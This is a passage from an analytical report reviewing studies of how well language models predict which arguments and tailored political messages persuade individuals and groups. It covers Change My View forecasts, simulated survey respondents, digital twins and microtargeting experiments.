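The experiments described so far average the responses of many people. Someone trying to win an argument instead needs to predict whether one reply will change one reader's mind. Models do this poorly, partly for reasons that would make it hard for any forecaster.

Most of the evidence comes from Change My View, the Reddit forum where posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected its discussions from 2013 to 2015, and later researchers have reused the collection. The forum is useful for this research because several people try to change the same poster's mind about the same claim, and the poster says which of them succeeded. But the posters have all accepted that they may be wrong, and moderators make them explain their reasons in at least 500 characters. They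 are probably more open to argument than most people.

### One reply and one reader

Chen and colleagues started with 2,262 posts where at least one reply earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each successful reply with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. Eight models, playing the original poster, then classified each reply separately by whether it had changed the poster's view.

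Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right half the time. The models' accuracy ranged from about 54% for GPT-4o-mini (Cohen's kappa 0.079) to about 59% for GPT-5.5 (kappa 0.178).

The models made very different kinds of mistakes. The first two columns below follow from the error rates Chen and colleagues report. The last column is an estimate of how often each model would rank a randomly chosen successful reply above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

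| | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 84% | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 38% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% | 56% |

The estimate assumes that a model gives each reply a score, that the scores follow a bell curve for each kind of reply, and that the model accepts every reply above some cutoff. If a is the share of successful replies accepted and b is the share of unsuccessful ones, the chance of ranking a pair correctly is

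Φ((z(a) − z(b)) / √2),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve and Φ turns a position back into a share. Gemini looks gullible and GLM looks stubborn, but they are about equally good at telling the two kinds of reply apart. They just have different cutoffs.

The bottom row shows Gemini's results with the third-person wording, which has it predict the poster's response as an observer. Gemini gave the same answer with both wordings only 41% of the time, yet its overall accuracy barely changed. As observers, all eight models were much more likely to predict that a successful reply would fail than that an unsuccessful one would succeed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster accepts arguments too readily because they are addressed to it. People tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that persuasion works better on others than on themselves.

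The change of wording lowered acceptance by about 24 to 26 percentage points for replies that used logical argument, compared with 14 to 20 points for replies that didn't. But the ranking of persuasive strategies stayed mostly the same.

### Cues that models misjudge

To find out what drove the judgments, Chen and colleagues estimated how features of a reply were related to the decisions of the posters and the models. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to be successful, or to be accepted by the model.

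| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models playing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that are not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists and similar formatting | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| Inclusive words, such as "we" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

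The models correctly predicted that long replies with links do well. But they favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while posters responded better to new material. Tan and colleagues had already found this preference among posters. It makes sense, since people have probably already thought about the points in their own post.

The table doesn't support Chen and colleagues' further claim that models respond more to formatting than people do. The two estimates are nearly identical. The estimate for models is significant and the one for posters just misses significance, which is unsurprising because there are eight times as many judgments from models.

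Models were also less likely to accept a reply when the original post was long, and more likely when the post contained many words like "I" and "my". The study can't show whether people share these tendencies. Every post contributed equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, so nothing about the post alone could predict which replies succeeded.

GPT-5.1 labeled each reply for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Purely emotional replies succeeded with posters 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. There were only about 60 such replies, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Replies that combined all three appeals were far more common, and the models accepted 66% of them when only 57% had succeeded. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to credibility. They may be right, but models could also overrate replies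 because they combine several kinds of appeal.

Whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy made no clear difference to how well models agreed with posters.

The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. Seven of the eight models gave mostly the same answers when Chen and colleagues repeated the test, so random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain their poor agreement with people.

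Agreement between the models doesn't by itself show that they share a mistaken idea of what persuades people, because two perfect forecasters of the typical reader would always agree and still often be wrong about a particular poster. The preference for familiar material is better evidence of a shared mistake.

### Choosing between two replies

Asking which of two replies did better avoids the problem of the cutoff. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, asked three older open models this about pairs of similarly worded replies. The models chose the successful reply 57% to 65% of the time. That is roughly as good as the results of Tan and colleagues, who got about 60% by choosing the longer reply and 65% with a simple method based on the words that the reply shared with the post.

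Training on past results improves forecasts. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, trained a small neural network that accounted for the order of a reply's points. It was right 69% of the time for opening replies, and 72% when it was also given the challenger's later replies in the same exchange.

Hoang and colleagues report an even larger gain. They had each language model rate both replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as how interesting they were and how likely people were to share them. They then trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict deltas from the ratings. Its accuracy was 73% to 83%, depending on which model supplied the ratings. Ratings of how truthful a reply seemed were among the least useful predictors.

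Most of the gain came from learning what had worked on the forum. When the researchers instead weighted the ratings using separate experiments on belief change, accuracy was only 54% to 64%.

The 83% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. It came from Gemma2-9B, which had been the worst of the three models when asked directly. Each prompt contained both replies, and Hoang and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled them. If the successful reply always came first, any difference in how a model rates first and second replies would reveal which one succeeded. Such a difference is plausible, because Labruna and colleagues found that models tended to choose the second of two replies from the same forum. For now, Hidey and McKeown's 69% is a safer guide to how well a trained method can forecast from an opening reply.

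### Following a conversation

Partway through a discussion, a forecaster can see how the poster is responding, which might make forecasting easier. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) cut off discussions at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models how likely the poster was to eventually award a delta.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means a delta and 0 means none, so lower is better. The larger model's forecasts scored 0.312, while giving every discussion the same probability, equal to the overall success rate, would have scored about 0.231. Rescaling the forecasts with a small amount of data improved the score to 0.238, still slightly worse than using the same probability for every discussion. The smaller model ended up at 0.236.

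Freeborn and colleagues got better forecasts by adding labels for the strategies that each reply used. Replies were more likely to succeed if they conceded points or showed empathy, and less likely to succeed if they attacked the poster's assumptions or changed the subject. This doesn't show that a challenger would succeed more often by conceding more, because people may find it easier to concede a point to a poster who is already being reasonable.

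A delta also doesn't record how someone's view changed along the way. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that asks people how much they agree with a claim after every message from an AI persuader. About half the people barely changed their views, while the rest tended to shift a lot early on and then move partway back.

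Moore and colleagues then compared three simulated targets. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt, and the second had a prompt that also described how beliefs related to the claim were connected. The third recorded those beliefs explicitly in a Bayesian network, which links beliefs by probabilities. For example, becoming more confident that short videos reduce attention spans would raise the target's belief that social media makes people stupid. A language model split each message into separate arguments, the system used these to update the network, and the language model wrote the target's reply.

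| | Human-likeness, out of 100 | Replay error |
|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 0.1429 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 |
| Ordinary prompt | 64.7 | 0.1454 |
| Prompt describing related beliefs | 64.2 | 0.1450 |

GPT-5.4 gave the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each type. The scores therefore show only which conversations looked human to another model.

Replay error is closer to a test of forecasting. The researchers ran the conversation with each simulated target, then compared its resulting beliefs with those of a real person who had started with similar beliefs. By this measure, the belief network was less than 2% better than the ordinary prompt. The test used 76 people and one claim, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

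All three simulations had errors 3% to 5% smaller than the human benchmark's, but that benchmark is easy to beat. One person's response predicts another's poorly, even when they start with similar beliefs. If responses follow a bell curve, always predicting the average gives errors about 29% smaller than using another person's response as the prediction.

Moore and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the ordinary prompt. They had one persuader only assert, turn after turn, that the claim was true or false. In a conversation about internet censorship, this moved the target with the ordinary prompt from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. On average, both prompted targets moved more in response to bare assertion than to GPT-5's arguments, whereas the belief network moved more in response to the arguments.

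The researchers ran this test only on simulations, so they are assuming that people would not be so easily moved by repetition, which seems fair. Of the six persuaders they ranked, the one that only repeated itself came second against the target with the ordinary prompt, first against the target whose prompt described related beliefs, and last against the belief network. A developer who trained a persuader against either prompted target could end up rewarding repetition.

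### Using models to score persuasiveness

Developers would like to measure how persuasive their models are without recruiting people each time. Anthropic tried this in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), when its best model was Claude 3 Opus. The researchers asked participants to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument, and also had models score the arguments. They report that the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments", but give no figure.

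Anthropic suggests that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding needed to judge persuasion. It didn't test these explanations against one another. Another likely cause is noise, because only three people read each argument. Suppose individual changes in support have a standard deviation of 1 point around each argument's true effect, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of three readers would have a sampling error of about 0.58, so even perfect forecasts would be expected to correlate with the results at only

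0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.58²) ≈ 0.46.

Many more automated evaluations have since appeared, and they often disagree. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, used adapted versions of nine published methods to rank the same 15 models as persuaders. Among the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation between two methods was only 0.25. Seven different models came first across the nine methods, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two methods and last on another.

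Part of the disagreement comes from refusals, which the main analysis counted as failures to persuade. Leaving them out raised the average correlation to 0.34. Some models also declined less openly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs in a task that required arguing for false claims. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A very persuasive model can therefore score low on such a task because it often declines to argue for false claims.

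These methods rank models by how well they persuade, so their disagreement doesn't directly measure how well models forecast persuasion. But seven of the nine use a simulated target, and anyone who relies on their scores treats the target's response as a forecast of a person's. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of the methods with a different model as the target and got fairly similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. As in the Change My View study, agreement between models doesn't show that either predicts people's responses correctly.

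### Why these results look worse than those for surveys

A kappa of 0.178 looks much worse than GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 across survey experiments partly because the scoring differs, and that correlation pools very different treatments. The share of pairs ranked in the right order is easier to compare. It is roughly 57% to 65% for single replies. For treatments with the same aim, GPT-4's correlations imply about 66% in survey megastudies and 59% in field megastudies. By this measure, the gap in accuracy between forecasting for one person and choosing among similar messages for a large group is fairly small.

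One person's change of mind is also much noisier than an average. Suppose one reply would persuade 10% of the people who hold a certain view, and another would persuade 6%. If exactly one of them earns a delta from a particular poster, the chance that it is the better reply is

(0.10 × 0.94) / (0.10 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.90) ≈ 0.64.

Even a forecaster who knew both percentages exactly would choose wrongly more than a third of the time. If 1,000 people read each reply, the results would rank the two replies correctly more than 99% of the time.

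Deltas are noisy in other ways too. Chen and colleagues count a reply as unsuccessful if it persuaded the poster only after further discussion. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. But choosing the earlier reply in each of their pairs was right only 54% of the time, so timing explains little of the difficulty of forecasting.

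Trained methods do better on the same forum, which is the best evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. A small network from 2018 got 69% of pairs right, so the replies contained information that the models Hoang and colleagues asked directly were not using. The preference for familiar material also suggests that noise isn't the only cause.

People find the task hard too. Hidey and McKeown's trained model outperformed novice human judges. Tan and colleagues asked people to judge, from posts alone, which of two posters was more open to persuasion, and the answers were no better than guessing. Poor forecasts on this forum are therefore weak evidence that models understand people less well than humans do.

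Results improve when the target is an average opinion. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared pairs of arguments on one topic, with about 58 people judging each pair. A model judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. Averaging the judgments removes most of the noise, but participants chose the argument they preferred, and the study did not measure whether it changed their minds. The higher figure could come from the averaging, from preference being easier to predict than persuasion, or from both.

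The selection of posters and replies may also affect the forecasts. Posters on Change My View have volunteered to have their views challenged, and Chen and colleagues note that Reddit's users tend to be young and interested in politics. The forum's rules also exclude low-effort replies, which would be the easiest failures to predict. None of these studies tests how much either kind of selection matters. Chen and colleagues also gave the models no information about the posters beyond the posters' own writing, so a model might make better forecasts with more information about them.

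Researchers could distinguish between several of these explanations by taking pairs of replies from the forum, showing each reply to a few hundred randomly assigned people who hold the original poster's view, and measuring how much their views change on average. If models ranked the replies much more accurately against those averages than against the deltas, noise or the selection of posters would explain most of the poor results. If the models still favoured the replies closest to the original post, the poor results would be due to the models themselves.

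## Predicting how audiences differ

A campaign may want to know which message is best and who will respond most to a given message. A model can rank messages correctly for every audience and still fail to predict which audience a message will move most. The figures in this invented example are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | Measured 6, forecast 5 | Measured 4, forecast 6 |
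| Message B | Measured 1, forecast 2 | Measured 2, forecast 1 |

The forecasts correctly rank A above B in both parties, and none is wrong by more than 2 points. But they predict that A works better on Republicans, when it actually works better on Democrats, and they also get the order of the parties wrong for B. A campaign using these forecasts would choose the better message for either party, but if it could afford to send A to only one party, it would choose the wrong party.

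In fact, forecasts can be very accurate within each audience without containing any information about how audiences differ. Let M be a message's average effect across two audiences of equal size, and let D be its interaction effect, so that its effects in the two audiences are M + D/2 and M − D/2. Suppose a model forecasts M perfectly and ignores D, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between its forecasts and the true effects within either audience is then

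σ_M / √(σ_M² + σ_D²/4),

where σ_M and σ_D are the standard deviations of M and D across messages. If σ_M is 4 points and σ_D is 2, the correlation is 0.97.

### Forecasts of interaction effects

In their 2024 preprint, Hewitt and colleagues checked GPT-4's forecasts separately for groups defined by gender, ethnicity and party. The disattenuated correlation between the forecast and measured effects was between 0.85 and 0.90 in every group. The forecasts were much worse for interaction effects, which are the differences in effect between groups.

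| | Effects that differed significantly | Raw correlation | Disattenuated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.3% | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Ethnicity | 7.2% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Party | 15.4% | −0.03 | 0.41 |

The first column suggests that there was often little difference to predict. Chance alone would make about 5% of interaction effects significant, so 6.3% is barely any evidence that men and women responded differently. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) similarly found, across 59 experiments, that political ads had small effects regardless of who received them (cited in Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*).

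Experiments can easily miss real differences between audiences, though. If two audiences are equally large, researchers estimate the effect in each from only half the participants, and the standard error of the difference between the two effects (the interaction effect) is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a 1-point overall effect takes about 39,000 people per group when researchers ask for opinions only once, so detecting a 1-point interaction effect takes almost 160,000 per group.

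How much of GPT-4's poor performance could be due to this noise? The share of significant results gives a rough answer. If the true interaction effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the experiments measure them all equally precisely, the reliability of the measurements is

1 − (z / 1.96)²,

where z is the distance from the centre of a standard bell curve that a random value exceeds, in either direction, as often as the results were significant. For party, z is 1.43 and the reliability is about 0.47. Perfect forecasts would then have a raw correlation of about √0.47, or 0.69, with the measurements. The same calculation gives 0.40 for ethnicity and 0.32 for gender.

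By this estimate, noise could hide a good deal of skill at predicting gender differences, but it doesn't readily explain a raw correlation of −0.03 for party differences. The disattenuated correlation for party is 0.41, but dividing by the square root of a reliability can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, so the two columns must come from different calculations. GPT-4 may have had some skill at predicting how the parties would differ, but the preprint doesn't establish it.

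The 2026 version of the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues adds a comparison of accuracy between groups. According to Bickley, the forecasts were broadly good for all groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. This difference could arise even if GPT-4 had learned no more about those groups than about others. Surveys of Americans include more white participants than Black ones, so they measure effects on white people more precisely, which raises the raw correlation. A correlation is also higher in a group whose responses vary more from one treatment to another. Still, an agency choosing a message for Black Americans would be wise to test more of its drafts on them before relying on the forecasts.

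### Predicting the opinions of debate voters

Before these results, Rescala and colleagues had tested whether models could predict how particular people would respond to arguments. They used debates from the now-closed website debate.org, where users voted on which side had argued more convincingly and reported which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Many users had filled in profiles with details such as gender, income and party, as well as their views on 48 issues.

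The researchers gave four models three tasks. The first was to say which side had argued better in 833 political debates, where the right answer was the majority vote. The other two used 751 votes on debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. In the second task, the models predicted a voter's stance before the debate from the voter's profile. In the third, they were also given the text of the debate and predicted the voter's stance afterwards. The possible answers were always "Pro", "Con" and "Tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

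| | Better side | Stance before | Stance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 60.5% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Four models combined | 61.9% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Crowdworkers | – | 39.3% | 39.9% |
| Individual voters | 60.7% | – | – |

Rescala and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority about as often as an individual voter did, and predicted stances at least as well as paid crowdworkers. They conclude that language models can tell as well as people can which arguments would persuade someone with particular traits.

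The third task doesn't really test that. Voters whom the debate doesn't persuade keep their stance, so a model could predict many of the later stances without reading the arguments. GPT-4 scored only 1.6 points higher on stances after the debate than on stances before it, well within the margin of error. A model that guessed people's existing opinions slightly better than chance, and learned nothing from the debate, could have produced the same results. Scoring only the voters who changed their minds would have been a fairer test of forecasting persuasion, though it would have left far fewer votes.

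The models also failed to use much of the information in the profiles. Rescala and colleagues trained a conventional classifier, a set of decision trees, to predict a voter's stance before the debate from their demographics and views on the 48 issues. The paper gives its accuracy as 58% in the text and 55% in a table. The 48 issues include abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, which may have made the prediction easy. But the same views barely helped GPT-4. Its accuracy was 42.7% without them, 42.5% with them, and 45.0% when it also reasoned step by step.

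### Simulated groups are too far apart

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but recent tests still find serious errors in how they portray groups. These tests compare simulated answers with real ones and don't include a persuasive message. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that simulations of individual people estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the simulations tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

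Pew's result for Republicans is compatible with the finding that GPT-4's forecasts were better for Republican samples, because Pew measured errors in opinions and Ashokkumar and colleagues measured errors in effects. Errors that are the same with and without the message cancel out, so a simulation can get Republicans' opinions badly wrong and still forecast effects well.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with survey data, including the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans) and the World Values Survey. When choosing which group to target, the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. A team relying on them would have targeted the wrong group in half of the General Social Survey cases and most of the World Values Survey cases. On up to 41% of questions about values, the models produced a nonexistent split between groups.

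Exaggeration on this scale can make a forecast for each group worse than no group forecast at all. Suppose two equally large groups differ by g points, so that each is g/2 from the overall average. If a model gets the average right but multiplies the gap by k, its error for each group is

|k − 1| × g/2.

Suppose a model correctly predicts the overall average of two equal-sized groups but exaggerates the gap between them. Using that average as the prediction for both groups gives an error of half the real gap for each, so it is more accurate than the model's separate predictions whenever the simulated gap is more than twice the real one. If the real gap is 10 points and the simulated gap is 30, the model is wrong by 10 points about each group and the average is wrong by 5.

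*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering subjects from health to crime. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, including people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

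Ratto found that models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. For example, they erased differences in people's reported access to services but exaggerated other differences by education, sex and race. Dividing every predicted gap by the same number would therefore not correct both kinds of error. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different directions on the same question, so averaging several models might cancel some of the errors.

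### How stereotypes would mislead a persuader

A persuader who relied on these simulations could waste effort on the wrong people. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, but the simulation shows 95% and 5%. The persuader would think hardly any Democrats were left to win over, when 30% of them don't support the policy. Republicans would seem impossible to persuade, even though 30% of them already support it.

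Stereotypes could also lead the persuader to send different messages to people who would respond the same way. In the next example, also invented, message A is more persuasive to members of both parties, but the forecasts rank B higher for Republicans.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | True effect 4, forecast 7 | True effect 4, forecast 2 |
| Message B | True effect 3, forecast 2 | True effect 3, forecast 4 |

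A persuader who follows the forecasts for each party would send A to Democrats and B to Republicans, for an average gain of 3.5 points. Sending everyone A, the message with the best average forecast, would gain 4 points on average. The forecasts help the persuader choose between the messages overall, but using them to tailor the choice to each party loses half a point.

A sensible persuader would shrink the forecast differences between audiences before acting on them. If the true and forecast interaction effects both average zero, and ρ is the correlation between them, the best linear estimate of a true interaction effect is

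ρ × (σ_true / σ_forecast) × forecast interaction effect.

If ρ is 0.4, close to the more favourable of the preprint's figures for party, and the forecasts vary twice as much as the true effects, the multiplier is 0.2. A forecast difference of 10 points between the parties then implies a true difference of about 2. In the example, A's forecast advantage over B is 5 points among Democrats and −2 among Republicans, which averages 1.5. Shrinking the departures from that average to a fifth of their size gives advantages of 2.2 points among Democrats and 0.8 among Republicans, so the persuader correctly sends A to both.

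The persuader still needs data on real people to choose the multiplier. If ρ is close to zero, as the raw correlations for gender and party suggest, the right multiplier is also close to zero, and the persuader should ignore the forecast differences. Trials of tailored messages test more directly whether acting on such differences makes messages more persuasive.

### Whether richer personal data would help

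Predictions about broad groups may not be detailed enough. Two Republicans of the same age can oppose a policy for very different reasons, so a model might need to know more about each person. Rescala and colleagues suggest that personality data could make models better at recognising what will persuade someone, though they also note that narrower audiences are harder and more expensive to reach.

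Researchers have tried to use this kind of data to make digital twins. They give a model a long record of what a real person has said, then ask it to answer new questions as that person. Early results were encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that made twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Another study made twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions and reported 88%.

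Relative accuracy divides the twin's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own earlier answers, since nobody is perfectly consistent. In the second study, the twins' accuracy before this adjustment was 72%, but even a random answer on a rating scale is often fairly close to the person's actual answer. The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

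Peng and colleagues ran a tougher test by inviting participants from the second study back for 19 new studies and putting the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a news article or apply for a job. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 83%. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people on each outcome.

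| What GPT-4.1 was given about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The long record did not significantly change accuracy compared with the demographic facts, but it improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. A model working from demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

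That could help a persuader find the people most likely to hold a certain view, but the improvement is small. If predicted and actual answers follow a joint normal distribution, a model with a correlation of 0.20 would put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for a model given only demographics.

Even with so much personal information, the twins gave stereotyped answers. Their answers differed by an average of 13% of the scale from those of the simulations based on demographics alone, and by 25% from those of the people they were supposed to copy. The twins' answers were also less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

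This is compatible with Pew's finding of exaggerated group differences, because a simulation can overstate the gap between groups while understating how much individuals vary. If every simulated Democrat rates a policy at 60 out of 100 and every simulated Republican at 40, the standard deviation of all the answers is 10. Real Democrats might average 55 and real Republicans 45, with individuals in each party spread widely around those averages. The simulation would then double the gap between the parties but greatly understate how much people differ overall. A persuader relying on it would miss the Republicans who are open to the policy.

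Better models haven't solved the problem so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the participants' earlier answers. Their highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Correlations were lower than average for political questions, which is discouraging for campaigns.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reached a similar conclusion in 2026, though Verasight is a survey company and so has a stake in the answer. The company tried adding voter records, information about people's attitudes, step-by-step reasoning and a better model, but none of these reliably made the simulated answers more accurate. Predictions of Donald Trump's approval rating got worse in one of the richer versions. Verasight's explanation is that the model, unlike an ordinary statistical model of survey responses,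 has never been trained on how these facts relate to the answers. This fits Rescala and colleagues' results, where the trained classifier made far better use of the voters' profiles than GPT-4 did.

Training on outcomes might therefore help more than longer profiles. But when Kolluri and colleagues tried it, their best model's answers matched groups better but individuals worse. Peng and colleagues suggest combining models trained this way with panel data, which follows the same people through many studies. Their one attempt to build twins on such a model, Centaur, did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is based on an older, weaker model.

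None of these studies tests whether a twin can predict how much a message will move the person it copies. Researchers can't observe a message's effect on one individual, because nobody can both read it and not read it, but they can test the forecasts on groups. Each twin would forecast how much a message will move its person, and researchers would then test the message on the real people in a randomized experiment. If the forecasts are any good, the message should have a larger effect among the half of participants with the highest forecasts than among the other half.

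For example, suppose the message raises support by 5 points in the first half and 3 points in the second. The twins' forecasts would reflect a real 2-point difference that a campaign could use, even if the forecasts for individuals were often wrong. Researchers could then repeat the exercise with forecasts based only on age, party and other demographics, to see whether the personal data helped. They would need a very large sample, because the 2-point difference is an interaction effect and as hard to measure as any other.

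## What tailoring messages to recipients has gained

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message to suit the traits of an individual or a narrow group. It helps only if people differ enough in which messages persuade them and the sender can predict those differences. Researchers have tested both conditions at once by randomly assigning people to receive tailored or general messages.

### How much targeting could gain

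The gain from perfect targeting is the average of each group's best effect minus the effect of the best single message:

gain = Σ w_g × max_m E(g, m) − max_m Σ w_g × E(g, m)

Here E(g, m) is the effect of message m on group g, w_g is the group's share of the audience, and "max" picks the message with the largest value. In this invented example, the two groups are the same size and the effects are in percentage points.

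| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Message B | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

Sending each group its better message gives an average effect of 3.75 points, only 0.25 more than sending A to everyone. If a forecaster identifies the better message for each group 60% of the time, the average effect is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 points in group 1 and 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.3 points in group 2. That is 3.45 overall, less than the 3.5 from sending A to everyone. The forecaster would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for targeting to do better.

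Targeting may also gain much less than finding a good message. Suppose a campaign has 10 messages whose average effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the effects within each group vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If both follow a bell curve, the best of the 10 will on average be 1.54 points more effective than a random one. Choosing the best message for each group would raise this to 1.54 × √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.72 points, a further gain of only 0.18 points. Stafford likewise thinks people expect too much of personalisation, while campaigners probably fail to exploit a lot of the variation between ads.

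### Choosing among tested ads

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the best evidence for targeting, from a trial that matched ads to people using experimental data instead of a language model's forecasts. The researchers first tested video ads on over 23,000 people. Each ad supported either the US Citizenship Act of 2021 or a universal basic income, and a control group received only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a machine learning model on the results to pick an ad for each person based on one to four of their characteristics.

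In the second phase, over 5,000 people each saw the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, the ad picked for them, or only the basic information. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, targeting by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad, but using more characteristics added no further benefit.

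The 70% is a relative gain, so its practical value depends on how well the best single ad worked. If that ad raised support by 2 points, targeting would add another 1.4. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common campaign situation.

Perhaps the extra characteristics didn't help because people who share a party respond in much the same way whatever their age or values. Or 23,000 people may have been too few to reveal the finer differences. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide a sample into 16 groups, and if the groups are equally large, the sampling error in each is four times that of the whole sample. A machine learning model can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by pooling information across groups.

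David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a company selling products online can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting. Political campaigns rarely get such clear feedback about votes or attitudes, so most of them would struggle to reproduce even the gain from tailoring to one characteristic.

### Writing a message for each person

A language model can write a new message for each reader, so there is no need for a stock of tested ads. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 participants. Some people read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their demographic and political traits. Others read a message tailored to the wrong traits, or one that GPT-4 wrote without any personal information. The table shows how many percentage points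 each kind of message moved people compared with a control group.

| | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four issues, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Overall, tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true result could be between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.8. On China and NATO, tailored messages did significantly worse. Tailoring to more traits didn't clearly help, and no single trait was better to tailor to than the others. Tailoring worked better on people aged 46 or older than on younger people.

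*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailoring with conversation in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in a generic message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

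The researchers expected the generic message to do worst and the interview to do best. Instead, the two kinds of message and the argument had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between approaches, but could have missed smaller ones.

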